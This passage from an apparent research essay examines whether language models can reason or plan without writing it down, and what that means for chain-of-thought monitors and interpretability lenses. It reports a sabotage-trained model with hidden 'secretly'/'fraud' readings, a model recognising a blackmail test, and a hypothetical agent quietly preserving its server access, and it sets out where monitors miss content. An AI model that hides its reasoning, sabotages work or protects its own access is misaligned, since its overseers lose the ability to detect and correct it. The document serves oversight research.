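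One such property is a model's need to write out its working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before it managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models reason better without written steps when their base model (the version before further training) has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the blogger draganover, collects more evidence of the link with perplexity. Because base models are trained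 to lower perplexity, developers can't easily avoid this side effect.

Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had found this control to be weak. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, its researchers gave 13 models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords, and no model complied more than 15.4% of the time. AISI now finds that recent models are better at leaving out specified content, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Both tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models hide something unprompted.

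Lindsey (2026) gives similar concerns in *Interpretability team priorities update* as a reason for changing the Anthropic team's research. As models do more work that doesn't appear in their text, reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. The team is therefore putting more effort into monitors that inspect hidden states.

These findings measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, which is different from its planning horizon. A model that solves a hard problem this way and immediately gives the answer may have a horizon close to zero. The two are related when the model writes other text before the answer. For example, a model that can solve the problem before it begins its explanation can settle on the answer hundreds of tokens before stating it. Unwritten reasoning ability makes long horizons possible, but it doesn't show that they are common.

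The decline may not be inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its output. This stage improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor. A model could get this reward by stating its choice early, even if the text didn't influence that choice. That would be fine for someone who only needs a warning, but the text would still be a poor explanation of the choice.

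### Reading words that a model hasn't written

Two methods from 2026 try to put the contents of hidden states into words. The first is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measured how a small change to a hidden state would alter the model's final-layer state at the same position and at every later one. They then averaged the results over positions and a thousand prompts:

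J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, position t), over all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a new hidden state by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are words that such a state tends to make the model write, either now or later. Because of the averaging, a high score shows a general tendency and doesn't mean the model will write the word in this particular text.

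A couplet gives the best evidence that the lens can detect content held for later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the "fight" component of the hidden states with "light", the line ended with "morning light". Both words rhyme with "night", so the swap changed the planned word and not just the rhyme sound.

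How far ahead the planned rhyme affects the text is less certain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter summary, describes the whole line as changing, but in the full paper's example only the last two words change. The researchers also made the swap at every position, so the experiment can't show where the model first used the planned rhyme. The rhyme was readable from the start of the line, and the example shows it affecting the text one word before the end.

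In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the component for "lightning" to the hidden states of the user's message. The model didn't write "lightning" until the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. The same happened with most of the concepts they tried. A hidden state can therefore carry content that has no visible effect until the reply requires it, although here the researchers had put the content there themselves.

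In a third test, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits while doing so. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top reading was "orange", though nothing in the copied sentence was related to fruit. Someone reading only the text would have missed this, but it isn't evidence of a long horizon, because the instruction was still in the prompt and the model could retrieve the idea again at each token.

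The lens can also mislead in either direction:

- When the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings. Swapping it for "French" had no effect on the continuation, which stayed in fluent Spanish, so the word was readable but not used.
- When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, although no numbers appeared in the readings. It must have been keeping track of the width in a form that the lens missed.

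The second failure is more serious for an overseer, because a reading with nothing suspicious in it doesn't show that nothing is there. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and the components it picks out make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and built an improved version that mostly discards them. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside researcher commissioned by Anthropic accepts the main claims and expects the lens to be useful, within limits, for suggesting hypotheses about strange behaviour.

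The second method is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to find "rabbit" at the line break in Claude Opus 4.6. It produces whole sentences rather than single tokens. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method's descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems. Recognising a test is a judgement about the present situation, so this result isn't evidence about what the model will write later. The post also notes that the descriptions change with the layer. This method's best evidence of content held for later use is again a couplet.

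### From rhymes to hidden aims

The people who worry most about latent planning are thinking of models that pursue an aim their developers don't know about. A model that plans a rhyme only eight tokens ahead might still keep such an aim for a whole task, because a rhyme and an aim are different kinds of content.

A planning horizon can be measured for a rhyme because a rhyme is one word with a known place in the text, but an aim need not have any fixed wording or any place where it must appear. Anthropic's researchers applied the Jacobian lens to a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, where the output looked unremarkable, the readings at the start of the response included "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". An unmodified model showed nothing similar. The sabotaging model may never write "secretly", so there is no later position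 to measure a distance to, and the aim has no planning horizon in tokens.

An aim can also last without any hidden state carrying it forward. Training can store the aim in the model's weights, which are the same on every run, so the model can form the same aim again whenever a request presents an opportunity.

An agent might tend to protect its own access to a company's servers. In one task it could leave an old password active, in another recommend postponing a security update, and in a third assign itself more permissions than it needs. If it settled on each choice only three tokens before writing it, an overseer who looked only at these horizons would think it was improvising. A horizon measures only how far ahead the agent commits to a choice, so the overseer would have to compare the choices across tasks to see that they all protect its access.

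To look for such an aim, researchers could give the agent many pairs of tasks with the same options, where keeping access would serve the user in only one task of each pair. An agent without the aim should keep access much less often when doing so doesn't serve the user. Researchers could then search for a direction in hidden states that predicts when the agent keeps access anyway, across tasks with no wording in common, and check whether removing that direction changes the choices in all of them. Rhyme experiments use the same tools to measure how far ahead a model commits, but here researchers would measure consistency across tasks.

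A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In an Anthropic test that tempted Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and the model never made a threat. When the researchers suppressed these and similar readings, it sometimes made one. Recognising a test might also change how early a model settles on a threat, so a horizon measured in an obvious test may not apply in ordinary use.

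A short horizon on one task doesn't rule out planning on others, since a model may prepare early only for what it can't easily retrieve later. A long horizon also isn't a sign of bad intent. For example, an agent that announces it will run the tests and then delete its temporary files has openly committed to the deletion well in advance.

### Is latent planning still modest?

Hanna and Ameisen provide the main evidence that the horizon is short, at least in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest model reliably anticipated the noun after "an", and even that model seldom prepared a rhyme far ahead. If this were typical of all language models, a monitor reading the text would rarely be more than a few words behind the model's plans.

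The same experiments suggest that it may not be typical for long. Forward and backward planning both improved with model size, but forward planning developed faster. This order is worse for an overseer than the reverse, because a model that represents later content but doesn't yet adapt the words in between to it gives a reader fewer clues to what is coming. In the experiments with the Jacobian lens, larger Claude models also tended to be better at representing a concept while copying unrelated text.

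But most of this growth is in how reliably models plan, not how far ahead. The choice between "a" and "an" always depends on the next word, so a larger model can get it right more often without planning any further ahead. Likewise, a couplet's line break is always about one line from the rhyme. The growth in unwritten reasoning is in how much work a model can do, not how far ahead it plans. There is fairly good evidence that latent planning becomes more reliable with scale, but much weaker evidence that it reaches further.

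The modest results are therefore a fair description of the models that Hanna and Ameisen tested, but weak reassurance about the frontier models of late 2026, which are far more capable and are the ones whose unwritten reasoning has grown. It would be a guess to assume either that the trend continues from 14 billion parameters up to those models or that it stops.

An experiment could separate reliability from distance by varying the distance. Researchers could ask models of several sizes for a paragraph of one, two, four or eight sentences whose last word answers a riddle. For each length, they would swap hidden states between two riddles while keeping the text fixed, and find the earliest swap that changes the last word. They would also have to make the riddle inaccessible to the model from that point on, for example by blocking attention to it, because otherwise the model could solve it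 again at the end. If swaps could change the last word from a greater distance in larger models, the causal horizon itself would be growing with scale.

For closed models, the developers would have to run this measurement themselves. draganover has asked every leading laboratory to publish the relationship between its base models' perplexity and the length of task they can do without written reasoning, measured in human working time. OpenAI has already done so. A curve of causal horizon against model size would measure something different, and an overseer would need both.
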